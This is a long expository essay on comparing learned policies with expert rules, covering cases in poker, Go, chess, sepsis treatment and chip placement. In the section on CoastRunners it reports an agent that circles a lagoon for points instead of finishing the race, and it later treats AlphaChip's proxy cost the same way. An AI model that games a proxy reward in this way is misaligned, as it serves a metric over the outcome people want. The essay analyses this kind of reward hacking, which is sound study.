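The lemma averages over the situations the learned policy reaches. Counting disagreements in the expert's games can be badly misleading, because one unusual choice may lead to positions the expert never sees.

Suppose a learned chess policy gives up a knight in an even position. If the expert rule took over then, its chance of winning would be 0.40 rather than 0.50, so the sacrifice has an advantage of −0.10. A few moves later, the learned policy finds an attack that the expert rule would miss, which raises the chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.65, an advantage of +0.25. The two advantages add up to a gain of 0.15. An analyst who studied only positions from the expert's games would find that the sacrifice lowers the chance of winning by 0.10 but would never come across the attack.

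Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". In one of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a row of 50 positions, and two of the three actions lead away from it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Records of its behaviour would include almost nothing about the positions near the goal, even if a good choice there were very valuable.

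The match rates for Go programs have this limitation. AlphaGo Zero chose the professional's move 49% of the time in positions from professional games, but that figure can't be used in the lemma to calculate how much its disagreements helped or hurt its play. Researchers would instead need to know what a professional would have done in each position AlphaGo Zero reached in its own games. This is easy to find out if the expert rule is a program, but takes much more work if the expert is a person.

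The expert's situations can also be used, because the lemma holds for any two policies and their roles can be swapped. The learner's gain is then the total value lost through the expert's choices in the expert's own games, with each choice judged by letting the *learned* policy finish. Either version is exact, but taking both the situations and the follow-up play from the expert is not, and in the chess example this makes the sacrifice look like a plain mistake.

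### Poker maxims that held and one that did not

The lemma gives the total value of the disagreements, but not their causes. A learner may have found something better, settled on an arbitrary convention, made an error, or pursued a different objective from the experts'.

The poker program Pluribus is a good example of improvement through self-play. Brown and Sandholm trained it to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). It started by playing at random against copies of itself and used no human games. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse every alternative would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and chose actions with higher totals more often. Training took eight days on one server and cost about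 $144 at current cloud prices.

During real games, Pluribus also searched for a better strategy in the situation it faced. Before playing its actual hand, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. If a player bets only with the best hands, opponents know to fold, so the player must also make the same bet with weak hands.

Pluribus then played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five players from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game), which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high rate against such opponents. But the standard error was 25, even after they used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck, so the result is less than two standard errors from zero. In a second experiment, two professionals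 each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 32 big blinds per thousand hands with a standard error of 15. Together, the two results make it quite likely that Pluribus was the better player.

The poker program Pluribus ended up playing as experts advise on limping, which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind. Professionals think this is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the amount. Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped.

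Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals did. A donk bet means calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the next round with a bet. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Sandholm works, most players see this as a weak move. They have a sensible reason to avoid it, since an opponent who was betting in the last round will often bet again, and a player who waits can then raise. But if the newly dealt card is much more likely to have helped the caller, the opponent may be too cautious to bet, and waiting gains nothing.

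The match can't show that the professionals were wrong about donk betting, because the winnings came from the whole strategy and, under the lemma, a positive total can contain negative terms. A direct test would compare the winnings of an ordinary copy of Pluribus with those of a copy banned from making donk bets. The maxim might also be good advice for people even if it is wrong for Pluribus, since someone who cannot balance donk bets across all possible hands would give away information by making them.

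### Habits that depend on the other players

Some disagreements are between options where neither is better in itself. AlphaZero's training runs split between two replies to the Ruy Lopez that seem about equally good, and a player can pick either one whatever other players prefer. In other games, though, a convention works only if the other players share it.

In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research described a small game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each earns what it pays, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Two copies of a program that train together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Two programs from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers and earn nothing. A sensible player paired with a stranger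 picks the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out.

The card game Hanabi has the same difficulty. Players cooperate to lay down cards in order, but each can see only the others' hands, and they may give only a few hints about colours and numbers. Experienced partners give hints extra meanings. One pair might use a hint about red to mean "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "throw away your oldest". Hu and colleagues found that programs which scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves averaged less than 3 with partners from other training runs, because they had learned private codes that those partners didn't share. When the researchers shuffled the names of the colours during training, so that no code could depend on a particular colour, the programs did much better with unfamiliar partners, including people.

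Brown and Sandholm explain why this doesn't happen in chess or two-player poker. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player can pick an equilibrium separately and their strategies will form an equilibrium. With three or more players, strategies chosen separately may not form one. In their example, the Lemonade Stand Game, everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the rest. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each of three players separately chooses an even spacing and takes a place in it, they may well end up close together.

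Diplomacy, a board game about war between seven European powers, provides a much larger test of this. Players move simultaneously and need support from others to make progress. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained an agent from scratch, without human games. In a two-player version, it was better than top human players. In the full game, the same approach produced an agent whose play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play. Because the method was similar in both games, the number of players is the most likely explanation for the different results.

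In the lemma's terms, the other players are part of the situation. A Hanabi hint can have a large positive advantage with a partner who knows the code and a negative one with a partner who doesn't. Whether such a hint is better than the experts' hint therefore depends on the partner.

### Errors that good results can hide

A learner may also disagree with the experts because it is wrong. The robot policy that Kiatos and colleagues trained to push objects cleared its target less often than either hand-written rule, so its departures from the rules did more harm than good overall. When a learner outperforms the rules overall, its errors are harder to notice.

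Rock-paper-scissors shows how a reasonable method can produce a losing strategy. Most people know that they should choose unpredictably. Brown and Sandholm consider a program that looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and assumes the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The program correctly calculates that every choice has an expected result of zero against such an opponent, so it may as well play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper, and the program would then lose every round.

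This reasoning is weak because it assumes, as the lemma does, that the opponents are fixed. A gain over the expert rule against one set of opponents may vanish when they adapt. For example, programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top human players at first, but people learned to win as they gained experience against the programs. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an unbeatable strategy.

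There is no such guarantee in six-player poker either. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady through the 10,000 hands, even though the professionals could track how each opponent tended to play, which suggests that it had no glaring weakness. But twelve days may be too short to find a subtle one.

### A boat that never finishes the race

The last kind of disagreement arises when the learner is trained toward a different goal from the expert's. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People who play it try to finish the race ahead of the other boats. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course and not directly for making progress.

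The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but its scores were on average about 20% higher than human players'.

Each of the agent's turns in the lagoon has a positive advantage if the result is the number of points, and a negative one if the result is the finishing position. The lemma is true in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the two results. In a study that reported only the score, this behaviour would have counted as an improvement on human play. The agent had found a better way to score points, but nobody wanted points for their own sake.

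### Tests that separate the four

The simplest test is to play the learned policy against the expert rule. This measures the overall advantage, so researchers don't need a theory about any particular choice, but they may need many games to detect a small advantage. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5/√*n* after *n* games. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is obvious after 100 games, when the standard error is 0.05, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 needs about 10,000 games to reach two standard errors.

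To judge a single disagreement, researchers can start from the same position many times, make the expert's choice in half the games and the learner's in the other half, and have the same player finish every game. TD-Gammon's playouts of its unusual opening moves worked like this. As the chess sacrifice shows, it helps to run the test twice, once with the expert finishing and once with the learner. If the learner's choice is better only when the learner finishes, people would also need to learn how to follow it up before they could benefit from it.

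Some small games can be solved exactly. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, this means finding an exact Nash equilibrium, which takes a few lines of algebra for rock-paper-scissors. Chess as a whole is far too large to solve this way, but researchers have calculated the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. In those positions, a program can look up whether departing from the expert rule turns a win into a draw, a draw into a win, or neither. If both choices win, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. However, a learner may do well in small positions and badly in large ones, or the other way round.

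To find out whether a learner relies on shared conventions, researchers should compare how well it plays with copies of itself, learners from other training runs, and people. A learner that does well with its copies but badly with everyone else has probably learned conventions that the others don't share. If it does badly even with its copies, the poor results have another cause.

To find errors that ordinary opponents don't exploit, researchers can freeze the learned policy and train a new opponent to beat it by any means. Others later used this method to find serious weaknesses in strong Go programs. A successful attack proves that the policy has an error, but the error may not be a disagreement with experts, who might lose to the same attack. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the policy has no such errors, since a better attacker may succeed.

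None of these tests would have revealed the problem with the boat unless someone had recorded whether it finished the race. The boat would have won a contest scored in points. Before running the contest, the researcher has to decide what result people care about, and then measure that result directly instead of the reward used in training.

### A treatment policy that nobody could test

In medicine, experts are often unsure what the right choice is, and researchers can't test each option 10,000 times, as they could in a game. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is an example. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They give intravenous fluids until these stop helping, then start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if the patient is still in shock.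 The right balance between the two treatments is still in dispute.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn a better policy from hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided each of 17,083 intensive care admissions into four-hour periods. For each period, the program used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states, and it classed the treatment as one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It estimated from the records how each treatment changed a patient's state, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward, counting 90-day survival as +100 and death as −100.

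The team tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors had used vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have used them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

If these two figures are right, deaths would fall from about 22% of patients to about 8%. That would be a very large improvement in a disease for which, according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed. It is at least as likely that the estimate was wrong.

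### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Nobody had treated these patients according to the policy, so the team estimated its value by importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 20% of the time in some state, a patient who received it there counts five times as much, to make up for the four in five who were treated differently. In the simplest version, a patient whose treatment differs from the recommendation even once has a weight of zero.

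The number of patients who count can become very small. The average stay lasted about 14 periods, so if doctors had a 50% chance of matching the policy in each period, independently of the others, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it throughout.

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that, in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the team had built. They argued that the scoring method was to blame. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly counts against a learned policy that would have treated the patient differently. A policy could therefore score well by departing from the doctors in the hardest cases.

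They also built their own version of the system from the published description. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during many hours when blood pressure was below the target.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score was misleading because it rested on the healthiest patients. But they pointed out that their own policy gave more vasopressor than the doctors did, so it could not have benefited from the same flaw in the same way. They also objected that the untreated patient was a single hand-picked example from a different model. That model had learned from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, so it could not learn much about when to start either.

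These objections are fair, but Komorowski and colleagues also concede the main point in their reply, writing about importance sampling that "when the two policies differ, little inference can be drawn." By the lemma, the policy can be better than the doctors only through the decisions on which it differs from them.

The records contain some evidence about those decisions because doctors differ from one another. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' choices matched the policy's recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found that doctors in a simulated ward prescribed widely different doses even when they had identical information. This variation makes a comparison possible, but it also means there is no single expert rule to compare the policy with.

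A comparison between doctors is fair only if their patients were alike, and doctors may choose a dose for reasons that the 48 measurements leave out. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes one such reason. When doctors and families decide that a dying patient should receive only comfort care, doctors stop the vasopressors, and the records often don't say why. A program trained on these records could treat stopping the drug as a cause of death, or learn to stop it in very sick patients who could still recover. Researchers have to find the comfort-care patients and remove them from the data, which is difficult when the records don't label them.

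### Error, improvement or a different goal?

The dispute over low blood pressure is partly about objectives. Jeter and colleagues criticised the policy for ignoring short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients, and cited trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. They think doctors who chase the blood-pressure target have the wrong objective, like someone who plays CoastRunners for points, while their critics think a policy that leaves low blood pressure untreated has failed to learn what the drug is for. The policy's recommendation is consistent with both views.

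Later work still faces this difficulty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes it as a trade-off. Imitating doctors keeps a policy close to the evidence but ignores which patients survived, while maximising the estimated value leads the policy to choose treatments that cannot be verified from the records. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) states that scores on a simulated sepsis benchmark, including those it reports, are not clinical evidence.

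The equivalent of a direct contest would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to the policy or to ordinary care, but no such trial has settled which is better. Imperial College London registered a small study of the system running in real time, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), with a planned enrolment of 64. It asked doctors whether the suggested doses seemed appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would change their prescription. Their answers would measure agreement, which cannot show who is right. The suggestions may also influence those answers, since doctors in the simulated ward changed 46% of their prescriptions after seeing the program's suggestions.

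A large trial, ARISE FLUIDS, has tested the general direction of the policy's advice by comparing less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors in emergency patients with septic shock. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after entering the trial, according to the SGEM (2026), a site that reviews emergency-medicine research. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors* reports that patients who received vasopressors early were less likely to get fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%).

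If the learned policy was supposed to improve survival by generally giving patients less fluid and earlier vasopressors, this result counts against that benefit. Much of its disagreement with doctors might then be between options that are about equally good for survival. But the trial gave each group one overall strategy for the first 24 hours, whereas the learned policy adjusts each patient's doses every four hours. It could still be better at identifying patients who need one treatment more than the other. The most efficient test would randomise only decisions where the policy and the doctor disagree and the doctor considers both doses safe, because decisions on which they agree can't contribute to any difference in survival.

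## What counts as surpassing an expert rule

A learned system can do better than an expert rule on average, in the worst case, with the same amount of computation, or on problems unlike the ones it trained on. It can meet one of these standards while failing another, so researchers may disagree about whether it has surpassed the rule. This can happen even with chess programs and chip-design tools, which they can run against rivals as often as they like. Treatment policies are harder to compare because it is hard to test them on patients.

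Suppose a delivery firm replaces its dispatcher's rules with a learned route planner. On nine days out of ten, the planner's routes are 5% shorter than the dispatcher's. On the tenth day a bridge closes, and its routes are 30% longer. The planner saves 1.5% on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30), but its worst day is much worse than the dispatcher's. It may also need an hour of computing where the dispatcher's rules need a second. An ordinary program could use that hour to try thousands of small changes to the dispatcher's routes, and might find better ones. If the firm then opens a branch in another city, it will have to test the planner there to know how well it works.

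| Standard | A learner meets it if |
|---|---|
| Average | Its mean result is better over a stated mix of problems or opponents |
| Worst case | Its result on the problem or opponent that suits it least is better than the expert rule's result on the one that suits the rule least |
| Equal cost | Its results are better when both get the same computing time or money |
| New problems | Its results are better on problems of a different kind from those in its training |

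The cost standard depends on how often people will use the system. If training costs *T* and each use costs *c*, the cost per problem over *n* problems is *T*/*n* + *c*. A system that costs $10,000 to train and $1 per use costs $101 per problem over 100 problems and $1.01 per problem over a million.

### A small network replaces Stockfish's formula

The clearest case of a learned rule beating an expert one with the same amount of computation is Stockfish, the chess program whose hand-written evaluation supplied many of the human concepts in the AlphaZero study. On 6 August 2020 its developers added an alternative evaluation called NNUE, a small neural network that takes basic information about the position as input. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move affects only parts of the network, so the program doesn't have to recalculate the rest, which makes it fast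 enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate the result of such a search without looking ahead.

Both evaluations use the same search, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, an advantage of about 93 Elo points. With twice as much time and eight processor threads, its advantage was 89 points over 40,000 games. The network version was stronger with the same time on the clock, even though it searched more slowly. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that it examined about half as many positions per second.

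The developers kept the old formula at first. A patch that same month used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the formula otherwise. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this hybrid could be up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo points. When one player is a queen ahead, a rough score is usually good enough, and the program can use the time saved on harder positions. Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

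The gap kept growing. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the program's documentation, reports that the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker and was removed in August 2023. A player with a 250-point advantage should score about 81 points in 100 games.

Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the Stockfish developers' reasons for dropping the formula. They had kept it in case it suggested new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but this "did not materialize". The formula made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and they no longer thought it worth maintaining, although they called it probably the best of its class.

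Removing the formula made Stockfish slightly weaker. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it lost about 2 Elo, or roughly three game points per thousand games. Stockfish had still been using the formula for positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. For these positions, the expert rule was still the better choice for the same computing time. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, added a second network to score easily decided positions quickly.

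The developers had frozen the old formula while they went on improving the network, so the 250-point gap might have been smaller if the formula had received another three years of work. The 2020 tests are a fairer comparison in this respect because developers had been tuning the formula up to then, and the new network was already well ahead.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

None of those tests included a search for the opponent Stockfish plays worst against. Researchers have done such a search in Go for KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

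The usual measure of worst-case play is exploitability,

exploitability = best result any opponent can get − result under perfect play by both sides.

If two perfect Go players swap colours from game to game, each scores 0.5 on average. An opponent who beats a program 97% of the time therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. The true value may be higher, because there may be a better opponent.

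In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. The attacker could run that network but couldn't see its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

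Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a hard-coded rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team then attacked the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win. Often this prediction changes only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. A novice who counted the empty points next to the ring would see the threat.

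This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting this one weakness. People can exploit it too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. The same player won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

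KataGo seems far better than people on average but worse than a novice in these positions. This doesn't show that human experts are less exploitable overall, because nobody has held a professional's play fixed and used over 2,000 days of processor time to search for a way to beat it. People also learn from a bad loss, whereas the frozen program repeats its mistake.

### Three defences that failed

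The problem would be less worrying if a little extra training fixed it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three possible fixes by training new attackers against each.

The first defence was to train KataGo against the attack. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The improved KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. Another attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't legally capture one in return.

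The second defence was an arms race in which the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence helped somewhat. All the attackers in the arms race used some kind of ring. To a person, the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular rings without learning how to resist rings in general.

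For the third, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of safety that fails for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new network played at about the level of top professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against this kind of network.

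Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such strange positions. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a program. In their arms race, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

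### A learning rule tested on new games

The rules a learning agent uses to improve are expert rules too, including temporal difference learning, which TD-Gammon used. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method for learning such a rule. The agent picks actions and makes extra predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. A second network sets the targets that the agent's outputs should move towards. The team adjusted this network so that agents trained by it would earn more reward.

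A new agent can then use the finished rule to learn a new game from scratch, so only the way of learning carries over.

Disco57, a version of the rule developed on Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, better than earlier rules designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. On the usual scale for Atari, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

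The rule also worked on ProcGen (a set of games with automatically generated levels), the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack, though none of these benchmarks was used to develop it. These results are more interesting than its Atari score, which could have meant only that the rule suited Atari's quirks. Hand-designed rules could suit those quirks too, since researchers have tested them on Atari for years. Disco103, a version developed on a more varied set of environments, did better still. But once researchers add a benchmark to the development set, it no longer tests the rule on new problems, so they need to keep finding others.

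The discovered rule is partly unfamiliar. Oh and colleagues report that its extra predictions anticipate events such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent's choices will be. They think automated methods may come to lead the design of such algorithms. The evidence so far comes from games, and a score that leaves out the worst quarter of results can't show the rule's worst-case performance.

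### Graph networks against a greedy rule

Whether a learner has surpassed the expert rule also depends on which expert rule it is compared with. Suppose a manager wants the largest possible team from five people standing in a row, each of whom refuses to work with the people next to them. Picking the second person rules out the first and third, and only one of the remaining two can join. A simple greedy rule is to keep choosing whoever has the fewest remaining conflicts. A manager who follows it starts at one end and gets a team of three, the largest possible. This is the maximum independent set problem, which becomes very hard to solve exactly when there are many people and a complicated pattern of conflicts.

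In 2022 Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a method for solving such problems with graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections between items. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) objected in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* that the networks did worse than old greedy rules on this problem.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had picked a single unrepresentative problem. They argued that the test graphs were sparse, meaning that each item had few connections, and that greedy rules should be expected to do well on such graphs. They pointed to their own work on colouring graphs, where the networks showed the potential to beat greedy rules on dense graphs. In reply to a second, similar critique, Schuetz and colleagues added that their critics seemed to treat the simplest type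 of graph network as representative of the whole family.

These are good reasons to test more kinds of graph, but a comparison on sparse graphs should still include greedy rules. If everyone expects a quick, simple rule to do well on a class of problems, a new method for those problems has to beat it. At most, the replies support the narrower claim that graph networks may be worth the extra computation on dense graphs. The subject has stayed contentious, and *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) later compared AI methods with classical algorithms on the same problem.

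### The dispute over chip placement

People have argued much more angrily about the layout of computer chips. Designers first place a circuit's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, and software then fits the small logic cells around them. A good layout has short wires, avoids crowding and lets signals arrive on time.

Google researchers treated macro placement as a game in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent places one macro at a time on a grid. Once the layout is complete, it receives a reward equal to minus the proxy cost, a quick estimate of quality:

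proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

A 2021 paper in *Nature* reported that a learning agent, later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as people's on all key measures. The researchers compared its layouts with those produced by Google's own chip designers, by a program called RePlAce and by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but less often over time, so that it doesn't get stuck too early.

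Markov (2023) disputed this in *The False Dawn*, concluding from two other evaluations that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that the *Nature* paper had left out details other researchers needed to check it. A version of this critique appeared in a computing journal in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

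In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the critics had never run the method properly. They said that one evaluation, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, had skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips first. It had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped some training runs too early and tested on older chip technologies. They added that *Nature* had investigated and upheld the paper, and that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips.

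Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini had led development of AlphaChip. According to their reply, Markov worked for a company that sells competing software and had co-written one of the two evaluations without disclosing it. Kahng had helped create RePlAce. It therefore helps to look at results that others can reproduce.

### What the later tests found

The most detailed results come from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised in 2025 to answer these objections. They used Google's own pre-trained network, allowed twice the recommended number of training rounds and added designs in a 7-nanometre technology. They also strengthened simulated annealing by running 80 searches in parallel and regularly replacing the weaker ones with copies of the best.

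The study compared results on three circuits, each in three technologies. Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had better timing in five of the nine, based on the figures in the study's results, although the count in its text is six. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on most of the final measures in five of six cases.

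One of the larger circuits shows how much the winner depends on the measure:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
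| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 hours' work |

Lower is better in every column. Annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true of the human layout. The proxy cost, which AlphaChip and annealing both optimize, was a poor guide to what chip designers want.

Cheng and colleagues checked this with 30 good AlphaChip layouts of another circuit. They compared rankings by proxy cost with rankings by each final measure, using a correlation that is +1 if the two rankings agree on the order of every pair of layouts and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total timing shortfall. At 0.09, the rankings agree on about 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As with the boat that circled for points, a system can get very good at such a score without getting much better at the task.

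The difference in cost is easier to judge. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's run on the circuit in the table would cost about $2,100, not counting pre-training, and annealing's would cost about $36. Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, which might have borrowed from it, so Cheng and colleagues also ran a 2019 version of that software on one circuit. The software's layout had wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but somewhat worse timing.

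The tests support Goldie and colleagues on one point, that leaving out pre-training can matter a great deal. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with pre-training. Even so, annealing produced wires 12% shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip did, in about a twentieth of the time.

None of this shows how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips, since those designs are secret. Google's continued use of it suggests that the company's engineers find it valuable, but doesn't show that a well-tuned annealer would have done worse on the same blocks. On public designs, the claim that AlphaChip surpasses the older methods has not held up, most clearly when the methods are given equal computing resources.

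Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, blaming the reward for the gap between learned and expert layouts. They trained reward models on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single design, and agents trained with these rewards did about as well as the experts on that design. One reward model identified the expert's choices almost perfectly on that design but did considerably worse on a very different one. Another was less accurate on the original design but generalized better, so a researcher who tested only on that design would have chosen the wrong model.

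### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers need to develop the expert rule as carefully as the learned method. When Cheng and colleagues improved the simulated annealing method they had tested in an earlier study, its proxy cost fell by up to 26% with a quarter of the processors. A learned method that beat the earlier version by 10% could have lost that advantage without any change to the learned method itself. Heuristics that machines write as code also need strong baselines, because a weak one can make a modest idea look like a discovery.

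The test should also be fair to the learner, so the complaints about missing pre-training were worth answering. If a method's main advantage is learning from earlier problems, a test without them leaves out that advantage. A fair test includes the pre-training and counts the resources it uses, spread over the number of problems people expect to solve.

One run of each method is rarely enough to compare them. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the same circuit, and the total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Over ten runs of annealing, it ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds. Comparing a single run of each could therefore have shown a large win for either method.

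Researchers testing a claim about the worst case should spend the same effort attacking both systems. If the claim is about new problems, someone other than the developers should choose them, ideally after both methods are finished. Chip designers have done this for years. Madden (2026) describes placement contests in which organisers create new test circuits every year and independent experts run the competing programs and check the results.

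## Does starting from human knowledge limit a learner?

AlphaZero began with no human games, but most learned systems get some help from experts. They may train on experts' choices, use features that experts designed, or optimize rewards that experts defined. Some researchers argue that a system trained to match experts can at best equal them, and that a system that starts from expert knowledge remains limited by it. They conclude that anyone who wants a better-than-human system should leave human knowledge out.

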